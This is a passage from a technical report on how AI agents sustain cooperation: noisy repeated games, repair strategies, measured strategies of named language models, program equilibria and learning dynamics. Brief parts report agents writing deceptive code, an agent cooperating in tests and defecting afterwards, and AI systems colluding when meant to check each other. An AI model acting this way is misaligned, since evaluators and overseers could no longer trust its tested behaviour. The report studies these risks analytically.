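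Let ε be the probability that a player does the opposite of what it intends, and pₜ the probability that it cooperates in round t. A tit-for-tat player cooperates if its partner cooperated and it makes no mistake, or if its partner defected and it makes one:

pₜ₊₁ = (1 − ε)pₜ + ε(1 − pₜ)

The gap between pₜ and one half is multiplied by 1 − 2ε each round, so pₜ = ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ᵗ. In the long run, each player cooperates half the time, however small the error rate is. All four combinations of actions become equally common, and the average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25, which agrees with the formula for noisy matches in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007).

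A smaller error rate only delays the decline. With errors 1% of the time and a continuation probability of 0.9, each player expects 29 points instead of 30, or about 2.9 a round, so an assessor could reasonably ignore the problem. If the match lasts 100 rounds on average, the expected payoff falls to about 2.53 a round. Agents that deal with each other thousands of times without a reset would average close to 2.25 a round.

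### Strategies that repair a slip

Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and forgives a defection with probability q. Forgiving more often repairs mistakes sooner, but it also makes deliberate defection more tempting. Call the four payoffs T = 5 for exploiting a cooperator, R = 3 for mutual cooperation, P = 1 for mutual defection and S = 0 for being exploited. In a very long match, a single deliberate defection gains T − R. The partner retaliates with probability 1 − q, which costs the defector R − S. Defecting once therefore does not pay if

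q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) = 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

Constant defection must also yield no more than cooperation, which requires q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P) = 1/2. The stricter limit is 1/3, the value that Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) use for these payoffs in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*. With a continuation probability of 0.9, the match may end before the partner can retaliate, so the limit falls to about 0.26.

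Contrite tit-for-tat keeps track of who is at fault. A player is in good standing if it cooperated in the last round, or if it defected while it was in good standing and its partner was not. Any other defection puts it in bad standing. Contrite tit-for-tat defects only when it is in good standing and its partner is in bad standing. After an accidental defection, the player at fault cooperates while its partner retaliates once. Both are then in good standing and cooperate again.

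Win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, repeats its last action after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0. If both players use it and one defects by mistake, that player gets 5 and defects again, while its partner gets 0 and switches to defecting. Both then get 1, so both switch back to cooperation.

The table shows what two players with the same strategy earn in a very long match. The formulas are approximations for small error rates.

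| Strategy | What follows a slip | Payoff per round | With 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | The players take turns defecting | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | Two more defections on average | 3 − 3ε | 2.97 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | One retaliation | 3 − 2ε | 2.98 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | One round of mutual defection | 3 − 5ε | 2.95 |

All three repairs recover nearly all of the loss, but they differ in how well they resist defectors. Win-stay, lose-shift has the advantage over the others that it stops unconditional cooperators from spreading by neutral drift. If it defects against one by accident, it gets a payoff of 5 and keeps defecting. But it does badly against a constant defector, because it cooperates every second round.

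A player that deliberately defects against win-stay, lose-shift gets T in that round and P in the next, when both players defect, and can then return to cooperation. Cooperating in both rounds would have earned it 2R, so in a very long match win-stay, lose-shift deters defection if 2R > T + P. With the payoffs used here, 2R and T + P both equal 6. Mistakes break this tie in favour of defection, since under the formulas of Imhof and colleagues a constant defector earns 3 − 1.5ε against win-stay, lose-shift, while win-stay, lose-shift earns only 3 − 5ε against itself.

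Shorter matches make this worse. With a continuation probability of 0.9, defecting and then returning to cooperation yields 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.9, while cooperating twice yields 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7. A platform could make win-stay, lose-shift stable with a small penalty that lowers the payoff for exploiting a cooperator below 4.8.

Contrite tit-for-tat is stable without any such change. Boerlijst and colleagues also find that it can invade a population of defectors as easily as ordinary tit-for-tat can, whereas generous tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift need help from other strategies.

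### How mistakes can make a strategy evolutionarily stable

Boyd and Lorberbaum's result that no pure strategy is evolutionarily stable relies on mutants that differ from the residents only in situations that never arise when the two play each other. If players sometimes make mistakes, every situation arises eventually, and a mutant that responds badly to one of them earns less.

*Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, by Robert Boyd, shows that a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of actions. Boyd calls this condition strong perfect equilibrium. Tit-for-tat fails it because retaliating is not the best response when a tit-for-tat partner defects by mistake. Retaliating starts a payoff sequence of 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worth about 26.3 points at a continuation probability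 of 0.9, while ignoring the mistake is worth 30.

Boyd showed that a modified tit-for-tat, such as contrite tit-for-tat, passes the test. Always-cooperate can no longer drift into a population that uses contrite tit-for-tat. When a partner defects by mistake, a contrite player retaliates and gets 5 points from a partner that accepts the punishment, while an unconditional cooperator gets 3. With errors 1% of the time and ten rounds on average, this difference is worth about 0.18 points a match, which is enough for a proof but small in practice. If the computing time needed to track standing lowers an agent's payoff by more than 0.18 points, always-cooperate has the advantage again.

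Always-defect also passes Boyd's test, so mistakes stabilise defection as well as cooperation. *Inefficient Stage Nash is not Stable* (Norman, 2018) is more favourable to cooperation when players are so patient that only their long-run average payoff matters. Such a player can occasionally try to cooperate with a defector, and give up if the attempt fails, without lowering that average. Under some patterns of mistakes, the defector would reciprocate and the attempt would raise the player's average payoff. Strategic stability requires robustness to every pattern of mistakes, including these, so it excludes permanent defection. It also excludes grim trigger, which cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. A set of strategies similar to win-stay, lose-shift contains a strategically stable set.

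How much this helps depends on the agents' patience and on the payoffs. Norman proves only a weaker form of instability when players discount future payoffs, and with a continuation probability of 0.9, even a short failed attempt to cooperate lowers an agent's total payoff. According to *Trembles may support cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, mistakes can stabilise some conditionally cooperative strategies, but only if the benefit of cooperation is neither too low nor too high relative to its cost.

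### When one agent misreads the other

The strategies so far respond to mistaken actions that both players see. An agent might instead misread a cooperative action as a defection, for example because its summary of the conversation is wrong. Its partner then doesn't know that a mistake has occurred.

Contrite tit-for-tat cannot recover when one agent misreads the other's move. The agent that misread retaliates, believing it is still in good standing. Its partner sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates, and the two then alternate defections as tit-for-tat players do, each blaming the other. Win-stay, lose-shift still recovers after one round of mutual defection, because its moves don't depend on who was at fault. Generous tit-for-tat also recovers, since it forgives imagined defections as readily as real ones. Boerlijst and colleagues describe another strategy, Prudent Pavlov, which replaces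 the rules about standing with simpler ones and is stable against both kinds of error.

Private misreadings also weaken the incentive to punish. Suppose both agents always intend to cooperate and each misreads the other 1% of the time. An agent that thinks it has seen a defection should conclude that it misread its partner, because nobody defects in this equilibrium. Punishing would only start a conflict, so the agent prefers not to punish. But if neither agent ever punishes, each can gain by defecting.

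Belief-free equilibria avoid this problem by making each agent's strategy a best response whatever its partner has seen. Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2004), in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, developed the general theory, and Olszewski (2007), in *A Simple Exposition of Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, gives an example with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In this game, defecting always gains 1 immediately, and a partner's defection always costs 2. Each agent cooperates if it thinks its partner cooperated, and defects with probability β if it thinks its partner defected. If readings are correct with probability a and the continuation probability is δ, both agents are indifferent between cooperating and defecting when

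1 = 2δ(2a − 1)β.

The left side is the immediate gain from defecting, and the right side is the expected loss in the next round. With 99% accuracy and a continuation probability of 0.9, β is about 57%. Each agent is then willing to punish because punishing does not lower its overall payoff, and the average payoff is 1.99 out of a possible 2.

The same indifference makes the equilibrium fragile. *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* (Heller, 2017) considers a population in which a few newcomers behave differently. In Olszewski's example, a constant defector earns as much against the residents as they earn against each other. When two defectors meet, each earns 1 a round, but a resident that meets a defector earns only about 0.56, because it still sometimes cooperates. Defectors therefore do better overall and spread.

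Heller proves that this problem affects every belief-free equilibrium with any cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A short series of invasions can always lead to permanent defection, which is evolutionarily stable. Heller also cites a result by Takuo Sugaya and Satoru Takahashi that, in general, only belief-free equilibria survive small changes in how players observe each other. Together, the two results suggest that defection is the only outcome robust to both invasions and small changes in observation.

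People don't seem to play these equilibria. The formula implies that agents should retaliate less often as their readings become more accurate, with β falling from 69% at 90% accuracy to 57% at 99%. But Heller mentions an experiment by Hitoshi Matsushima and colleagues in which subjects retaliated more severely when their information was more accurate.

Heller's result has exceptions, since cooperation can be stable if both players tend to misread the same events or if they can publicly report what they saw. Whether it can be stable when misreadings are independent and players cannot communicate remains open. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) describes a noisy experiment by Fabian Dvorak and Sebastian Fehrler in which communication helped. Even in the experiment's most accurate condition, 10% of signals were wrong, yet every subject who could talk before each round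 adopted a lenient, forgiving strategy.

AI agents could also share a log of their actions, so that if one misreads a move, both can see the mistake. The log itself might contain errors. For example, the software in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* records an unreadable reply as a defection. Contrite tit-for-tat would still work, but only if an agent accepts punishment for a logged defection even when it intended to cooperate.

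### How language models respond to a defection

Earlier language models differed widely in how readily they forgave defection. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025) found in *Nicer than Humans* that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 rarely retaliated against opponents that defected less than 30% of the time. Akata, Schulz and colleagues found in *Playing repeated games with large language models* that GPT-4 tended not to forgive even a single defection.

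A match in which everyone cooperates doesn't show how the players would respond to a defection. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, therefore told each model the outcome of the previous round and asked for its next action, repeating this 50 times for each possible outcome. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. After mutual cooperation, the four models in the table always cooperated. The middle columns show how many times out of 50 they cooperated after the other outcomes. The last column gives the calculated behavior of two copies of each model after one mistake, assuming they follow these strategies and make no more mistakes.

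| Model | After being exploited | After exploiting its partner | After mutual defection | Two copies after one slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Take turns defecting |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 21 | Cooperate again after nine or ten rounds on average |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | Defect for the rest of the match |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 49 | 28 | Cooperate again after about four rounds on average |

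Pal and colleagues identify Claude's strategy as Forgiver. Two copies of it do not recover from a single slip by themselves. The player that slipped cooperates while its partner retaliates, but then retaliates in turn, as if its partner had committed a new offence. Any second slip restores cooperation, so in the long run the pair would cooperate three quarters of the time, compared with half for a tit-for-tat pair. GPT-5, the fifth model, cooperated 27 times out of 50 after exploiting its partner, so two copies of it would probably recover within a few rounds.

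These predictions assume that the models consider only the last round. When Pal and colleagues had the models play each other for at least ten rounds, every model cooperated throughout, so those matches did not test whether cooperation recovers after a mistake. The strategies also changed with the wording of the prompt. Adding "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini defect almost always. An assessor would therefore need to repeat the questions with the prompt the agents will use.

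Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, forced a defection to test whether cooperation would recover. Two Gemini Pro agents repeatedly chose how much to produce, and higher total production lowered each agent's profit per unit. By round 5, both had settled on the cooperative quantity of 3.75, which earned each about 28.1. In round 6, the researchers made one agent produce 5.625, which raises its profit to 31.6 and lowers its partner's to 21.1 if the partner stays at 3.75. The partner retaliated by producing 5. In round 7, the researchers cut the defector's production to 2.5, and the partner returned to 3.75.

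This recovery resembles contrite tit-for-tat, because the offender made a costly concession before cooperation resumed. It does not show that the partner would have forgiven an offender that only went back to 3.75. The retaliation may also partly reflect instructions, since Yao and colleagues' prompt for a similar bidding game tells agents to punish exploitation. In larger groups, agents that could see only the total production behaved erratically and did not reach the cooperative outcome. They could calculate their own profits from the total, but could not tell who had deviated.

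More recent models can still be slow to return to cooperation after a defection. In the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. The model mostly played tit-for-tat and rarely defected first, but it punished defections for longer than people did.

### Whether models respond to the length of the match

Future punishment deters defection less when the match is more likely to end, so cooperation should be harder to sustain. Pal and colleagues told the models that the match would end after each round with a probability of 1%, 10%, 20% or 50%. Claude's and Llama's answers did not change with the probability. As the probability rose, Gemini cooperated less in the first round and after mutual cooperation, and GPT-5 cooperated less after exploiting its partner and after mutual defection.

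The strategies of the two models that adapted, Gemini and GPT-5, were not Nash equilibria at any of these probabilities. Llama's strategy was an equilibrium at all four, because the model switched to grim trigger when the prompt mentioned that the match might end. Without that sentence in the prompt, Llama had played a version of generous tit-for-tat. Adding it therefore made Llama's cooperation more secure against deliberate defection but much less able to survive a mistake.

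Claude's Forgiver strategy fails for the same reason as win-stay, lose-shift. A constant defector alternates between 5 points and 1 point, which is worth more than 3 points every round if the match might end. At a continuation probability of 0.9, the defector expects about 31.1 points, compared with 30 for a cooperator.

When the models knew the match would last exactly ten rounds, only GPT-5 defected in the final round, and no model defected earlier. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* also found large differences between developers in such matches. Anthropic's frontier models cooperated 57% of the time in the final round, while the newest Google models cooperated until punishment was no longer possible and then always defected. An assessor who saw only the earlier rounds could not tell whether an agent cooperated out of habit or because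 it expected to be punished for defecting.

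## Agents that can read each other's code

An agent that could read its partner's code would know whether the partner's cooperation depends on the threat of punishment. Reading code can also make cooperation an equilibrium in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where there are no later rounds in which to punish defection. In a program game, each player submits a program instead of an action. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs an action, and the players get the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz called a Nash equilibrium of the program game a program equilibrium.

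Defecting still earns more than cooperating against any fixed action. But if a player submits a different program, the other program may act differently in response, so a player that defects can lose its partner's cooperation.

### Cooperating only with exact copies

The simplest program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. A player that submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so the pair is a strict equilibrium.

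In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) points out that an irrelevant change, such as an added comment, ends the cooperation. Two developers' agents would also defect against each other if they implemented the same rule in different programming languages.

The refinements do not detect this weakness. Adding a comment lowers a player's payoff from 3 to 1, just as deliberate defection would, and the equilibrium is strict because every change lowers the payoff. In practice, cooperation depends on how likely two developers are to submit identical text. A match could be very likely if both download the program from the same place, but is close to impossible if each writes its own.

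When players can choose only always-cooperate, always-defect or the exact-copy program, the payoff table is the same as in the mediator game, with the exact-copy program in place of delegating. The earlier results therefore apply here too, and both players choosing always-defect is not a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium.

### Cooperation by proof

FairBot cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. A sound proof system proves only true statements, so FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

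The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots play each other. Each program's search seems to depend on the result of the other's, so one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and none initially gave a correct answer with a valid argument for it.

The two FairBots cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. By the theorem, a proof system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. Here, P is the statement that both FairBots cooperate.

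1. If P had a proof, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, so P would be true.
2. Step 1 follows directly from FairBot's code, so the proof system can prove it.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P.
4. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of the proof, but a real program has to stop searching eventually. Critch proved a version for proofs of up to a fixed number of characters, and showed that two FairBots cooperate if the limit is large enough. The result also covers programs with different code and different limits, provided each one cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and searches for longer proofs when the other's code is longer.

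Two FairBots are an equilibrium because each earns 3, and no program can earn more than that against FairBot. The equilibrium is not strict, because always-cooperate also earns 3 against FairBot. A variant called PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against always-defect. PrudentBot therefore exploits always-cooperate, which stops unconditional cooperators from drifting into a population of PrudentBots.

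FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate, so it defects against a program that cooperates 99% of the time. An agent with a small error rate written into its code could therefore lose FairBot's cooperation altogether.

### Cooperation by simulation

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) notes that proving anything about a large neural network may be impossible. Another program can still run the network to see what it does, but two programs that simulate each other could go on forever. Caspar Oesterheld's solution, the ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against FairBot and copies that program's action.

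If ε is 0.1, a chain of these grounded simulators is ten programs long on average. The last program cooperates without simulating anything, and each earlier one copies the action of the program it simulates, so both players cooperate.

Against always-defect, a simulator with ε = 0.1 cooperates 10% of the time.

| | Grounded simulator | Always-defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded simulator** | 3, 3 | 0.9, 1.4 |
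| **Always-defect** | 1.4, 0.9 | 1, 1 |

These payoffs are exactly one tenth of those for tit-for-tat and always-defect in the repeated game with continuation probability 0.9. Each level of simulation acts as a round of the repeated game. Cooper and colleagues prove a general correspondence of this kind for an extended version of the program. In both games, the cooperative strategy is the better choice if the partner uses it with probability above 1/17.

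With these payoffs, two simulators are an equilibrium only if ε, the probability of cooperating outright, is at most 1/3. Always-defect gets 1 + 4ε against the simulator, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation if ε is below 1/2. But a program that defects only some of the time can do better. If ε is 1/2, a program that defects half the time meets cooperation 75% of the time and averages 3.125. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022), the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is 4 instead of 5, and the limit is 2/3.

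### Which designs cooperate with each other

Oesterheld proves that FairBot, PrudentBot and the grounded simulator all cooperate with one another, and that every pairing is an equilibrium. The same holds for a fourth design, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other's. PrudentBot needs some tolerance when it checks a simulator, because the simulator occasionally cooperates with always-defect. The exact-copy program cooperates with none of the four. Developers can therefore choose different designs and still cooperate, as long as their programs don't compare texts.

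Oesterheld mostly sets aside limits on proof length, but they could matter for PrudentBot. Before cooperating with FairBot, PrudentBot must prove that FairBot would defect against always-defect, which means proving that FairBot's proof search would fail. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, explain that a proof of this failure may be longer than the search limit, depending on an open problem in logic. If the proof is too long, a PrudentBot with the same limit as its partner defects against both FairBot and a copy of itself.

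### Which payoffs simulation can support

Tennenholtz proved that programs that compare their texts can support any combination of payoffs that the players can reach by choosing independently, provided each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Programs that simulate each other may never finish when there are more than two players. With three players, each program would simulate two others, each of which would simulate two more. If ε = 0.1, the probability that this process ever ends is at most 1/9.

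Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines the number of levels of simulation, and every simulated program starts at a lower level than the program running it. With this change, simulation supports every combination of payoffs that the players can reach together in which each gets strictly more than the others could limit it to.

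Without shared random numbers, simulation can support fewer outcomes. In one of the paper's examples, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate, and a lone defector takes 14. If two of them hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9. A pirate can defect 75% of the time in a way that each of the others independently detects at most 75% of the time. They then both hire a lawyer only 9/16 of the time, so the defector averages 10.75 pieces. Defecting in response doesn't deter it either. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared random numbers, no program in a broad class of simulation-based programs can support full cooperation in this game.

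### Trembles over programs

In a program game, a tremble means submitting the wrong program. The table shows what happens when the library consists of always-cooperate, always-defect and one of the designs, assuming that the proof-based programs can find the proofs they need.

| Program added | Two copies of it | Two always-defect programs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-copy program | Strict | Not perfect |
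| FairBot | Perfect, not strict | Perfect, not proper |
| PrudentBot | Strict | Not perfect |
| Grounded simulator, ε = 0.1 | Perfect, not strict | Strict |

In the library with FairBot, mutual defection is perfect but not proper. Always-defect earns 2 more than FairBot if the partner submits always-cooperate by mistake, and 2 less if the partner submits FairBot by mistake. Mutual defection is perfect because always-cooperate can be the more common mistake. Properness requires always-cooperate to be much rarer, because it loses a point against a defector and FairBot loses nothing. FairBot then earns more on average than always-defect, so mutual defection is not proper.

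The exact-copy program and PrudentBot exploit always-cooperate as well as always-defect does, so no mistake in these libraries makes always-defect a better choice than either. The grounded simulator, however, sometimes cooperates with defectors. A player who switches to it alone from mutual defection therefore loses 0.1 points, and mutual defection passes every test that strict equilibria pass.

The choice of programs in the library can change the verdict. Without always-cooperate, FairBot weakly dominates always-defect, and mutual defection is no longer a perfect equilibrium. An assessor might leave out always-cooperate because no sensible developer would submit it, but doing so would change the conclusion about programs that developers might well submit.

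### Eight programs that read each other fully

Duclaux and colleagues studied a library of eight programs playing a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3 for exploiting a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for being exploited. They verified the outcome of every pairing with the proof checker Lean, although two of FairBot's pairings depend on the open problem about proof length. For those two, the results below assume that FairBot does not find the proof it needs.

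One of the eight is CupodBot, FairBot's mirror image, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. The outcome of its match against FairBot had been an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues noticed that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. A program and its mirror image must therefore take opposite actions against each other. Since no program can exploit FairBot, FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

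The equilibria of the eight-program game form three separate components:

- Both players always cooperate and get 2 each. Every equilibrium in this component gives FairBot a probability of at least 1/9.
- Both players mix always-cooperate, OBot and EBot, and get 1.5 each. OBot cooperates only with always-cooperate, while EBot exploits always-cooperate but cooperates with its own copy.
- Both players always defect and get 0.

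Duclaux and colleagues report enough outcomes to apply the tremble test, which for two players means looking for weakly dominated strategies. TitForTatBot does whatever its opponent would do against always-cooperate. FairBot weakly dominates both TitForTatBot and CupodBot, so the cooperative equilibria that pass the test use only FairBot and always-cooperate. FairBot's probability must now be at least 1/3, because otherwise always-defect would earn more than 2.

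The partly cooperative equilibrium fails the test because another strategy never does worse against any of the eight programs and sometimes does better. The equilibrium strategy mixes 1/2 always-cooperate, 1/3 OBot and 1/6 EBot. The better strategy mixes 5/12 always-cooperate, 3/12 FairBot, 2/12 always-defect and 2/12 OBot.

Two always-defect programs pass, but only because the library includes always-cooperate. Always-cooperate avoids being weakly dominated only because the library also includes OBot. Without OBot, the only fully cooperative equilibrium to pass would be the one in which both players always submit FairBot.

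Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs gained share. Every population they started at random reached full cooperation. In most of them, FairBot ended up alongside always-cooperate and TitForTatBot, which earn the same as FairBot when nobody defects. Drift therefore remains a danger, as in the repeated game, because defectors can invade a mixture of FairBot and always-cooperate once always-cooperate's share exceeds 2/3.

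### Partial transparency

Real agents rarely see all of each other's code. They might know only which company built their partner, or be able to test it without seeing its weights. In Duclaux and colleagues' model of partial transparency, each program receives the probability that it faces each possible partner. It cooperates if the programs it would cooperate with have a combined probability of at least α, a threshold that represents its caution.

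The researchers measured transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the partner's identity that this information removes. They varied it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, at nine levels of caution. They also compared information that groups programs by behavior with information that groups them by code similarity.

| Caution (α) | Kind of information | Transparency at which full cooperation becomes an equilibrium |
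|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Similar code | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | Similar behaviour | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | Similar behaviour | 0.48 |
| 1 | Either | 1 |

The change is abrupt. With a caution of 0.8 and information about behaviour, every equilibrium is mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears and every simulated population reaches it. Below the threshold, populations end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of low transparency where they cycle without settling. The exact thresholds depend on the library and the rule for turning probabilities into actions, so an assessor could not apply them directly to other agents.

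Duclaux and colleagues prove a more general result for games in which each player can replace its program with one that looks the same to its partner but takes any action the player likes. If players do not randomise over programs, the equilibrium outcomes are the same as in the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. Even a large amount of information about a partner is therefore useless if none of it is tied to what the partner will do.

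The result also applies to testing. If an agent can tell a test from the real interaction, its developer can make it cooperate in every test and defect afterwards. Passing the tests then gives its partner no reason to cooperate.

Greater transparency never removes mutual defection as an equilibrium either, because an agent that always defects will do so whatever it learns about the other agent. Duclaux and colleagues are mainly concerned that transparency could help AI systems collude when they are supposed to check each other's work, a problem discussed in a later section.

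### Agents that respond to each other's parameters

Neural networks consist of numerical parameters rather than readable rules. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, model this with two agents that each choose a single number, θ₁ or θ₂. The first agent cooperates with probability

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ₁ + γθ₂)),

and the second agent's formula is the same with the two numbers swapped. The coupling γ measures how strongly each agent's behaviour responds to the other's parameter. At γ = 0, neither responds at all.

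Suppose both numbers start at zero, so that each agent cooperates half the time. If the first agent raises its number slightly, its own probability of cooperating rises by a quarter of the increase, and its partner's rises by γ times as much. Cooperating instead of defecting lowers the first agent's payoff by 2 if its partner cooperates and by 1 if its partner defects, or 1.5 on average. Having a partner that cooperates instead of defecting raises the first agent's payoff by 3 if it cooperates and by 4 if it defects, or 3.5 on average. Raising the number therefore increases the agent's expected payoff if 3.5γ > 1.5, which means γ > 3/7.

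For payoffs of T for exploiting a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for being exploited, the general threshold is

γ* = (T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S),

provided that the denominator is positive. In the stag hunt from earlier sections, R = 9, T = 7, P = 8 and S = 0, so the threshold is 6/8 = 3/4.

Todorov and colleagues tested the formula in four games with gradient ascent, in which each agent repeatedly adjusts its number in the direction that raises its own payoff. The agents learned to cooperate at close to the predicted coupling. This threshold applies only to the direction of learning near the starting point, and the agents may not end up at an equilibrium. They limited each number to between −5 and 5 and checked whether the point where both are 5 is an equilibrium. At a coupling of 0.7, an agent can gain about 1 point by lowering only its own number,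 because its partner still cooperates at least 82% of the time. At 1.5, neither agent can gain this way.

The stronger coupling works partly by removing the option to defect. If the partner's number is 5 and the coupling is 1.5, an agent that lowers its own number to −5 still cooperates 92% of the time, while its partner's rate falls to 8%. Outside the model, a developer could replace the agent with one that ignores its partner's parameters. An assessor would have to add that option to the game before relying on the result.

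In another experiment, the agents also learned how strongly to respond to each other. They reached high payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma when they started with a coupling of 1.5, but did not reliably discover cooperation when they started with no response to either number. Gradient learning may therefore be able to preserve a cooperative link between agents but not create one.

### Language models that write programs

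Language models can write programs and read their opponents' code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models understand such code. They showed each model 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. After the researchers removed comments and informative class names, the best model tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. When they replaced nearly all names in the code with meaningless strings, it was still right 84% of the time. Programs that randomise were harder to classify.

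A simple calculation suggests that this accuracy could be enough to deter open defection. Suppose two agents each read the other's code, cooperate if they judge it cooperative, and judge correctly 88% of the time, independently. Each averages about 2.87 in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. An agent that always defects against such a partner averages 1.48. Cooperating in this way scores higher than defecting at any accuracy above about 63%. But a defector has reason to write code that looks cooperative, and the test did not include strategies written to mislead the models.

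Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play one another. Each program played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and could read its opponent's code while it ran. Each agent then saw the results and its opponent's program and wrote a new version of its own, for ten versions in all. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to use deception where it helped.

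The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first version and much less afterwards. The agents still adapted to each other by rewriting their programs between matches, and only 9.9% of the later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous one. But the programs became simpler and more like tit-for-tat. Cooperation in these matches therefore seems to have depended mainly on repetition, not on conditional commitments like FairBot's.

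The researchers used the average payoffs to simulate how the three types would spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of non-deceptive agents and a population of deceptive ones were each stable. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take coins that reduce their opponent's score, the plain payoff maximisers took over. The deceptive agents did not substantially outperform their opponents in either game, although they were the only ones that often wrote code mainly to mislead.

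*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a language model repeatedly revises one agent's program to perform better against its partner's current code. Each revision is based on the payoffs and on tests of whether the program runs correctly. The method solved several coordination games and a task in which agents gather food together. The agents gain by working together in these tasks, so the results provide little evidence about programs whose authors would benefit from hiding a defection.

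## Further training and fine-tuning

Developers often keep training agents after an assessor has tested them. They may let the agents learn from their results against one another, or fine-tune one of them for an unrelated task. Such training can move the agents away from even an equilibrium that passes every strategic test, depending on how they learn and how much an update changes their behaviour.

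### Learning from running scores

Most of the relevant theorems concern a family of learning methods called follow-the-regularised-leader. An agent scores each action by adding up what that action would have earned in every past round and multiplying the total by a learning rate. It chooses high-scoring actions more often, but a penalty called a regulariser keeps it from committing to one too early. With the entropic regulariser, the probability of each action is proportional to e raised to the power of its score.

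In the stag hunt, cooperating earns 10q − 8 more than playing safe if the partner cooperates with probability q. With a learning rate of 0.1, the gap between the scores for the two actions changes by 0.1(10q − 8) each round. If both agents start by cooperating 90% of the time, they cooperate 90.9% of the time in the next round. If both start at 70%, they fall to 67.9%. Close to full cooperation, the gap grows by about 0.2 each round, so the probability of playing safe shrinks by about 18%.

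*No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) proved that only strict equilibria can be both stable and attracting in the continuous-time version of these methods, which includes the replicator equation. *Survival of the strictest* (Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos, 2021) extended the result to agents that learn in separate rounds from noisy information, even if each agent sees only the payoff of the action it took. Agents that start close enough to a strict equilibrium stay close and converge to it with a probability as near to one as desired. The probability cannot reach one because a single unlucky payoff estimate might drive an agent away for good. The proof also requires limiting the errors in those estimates, which in practice means lowering the learning rate over time.

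This requirement is stricter than the index condition. The game between the agent that cuts corners and the partner that checks its work has a single mixed equilibrium with an index of +1, but learning does not settle there because it converges only to strict equilibria.

A developer might point instead to a guarantee of no regret, which means that no fixed action would have earned the agent noticeably more on average over the past rounds. That guarantee is much weaker. *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games* (Boone and Mertikopoulos, 2023) gives an example with four actions, where B always earns 1/3 less than A and D always earns 1/3 less than C. Suppose both agents play B together in half the rounds and D together in the other half, earning 2/3 each per round. An agent that played A throughout would have earned 1 in half the rounds and 0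 in the rest, or 1/2 on average. Neither agent has any regret, although both use only strictly dominated actions.

### Sets closed under better replies

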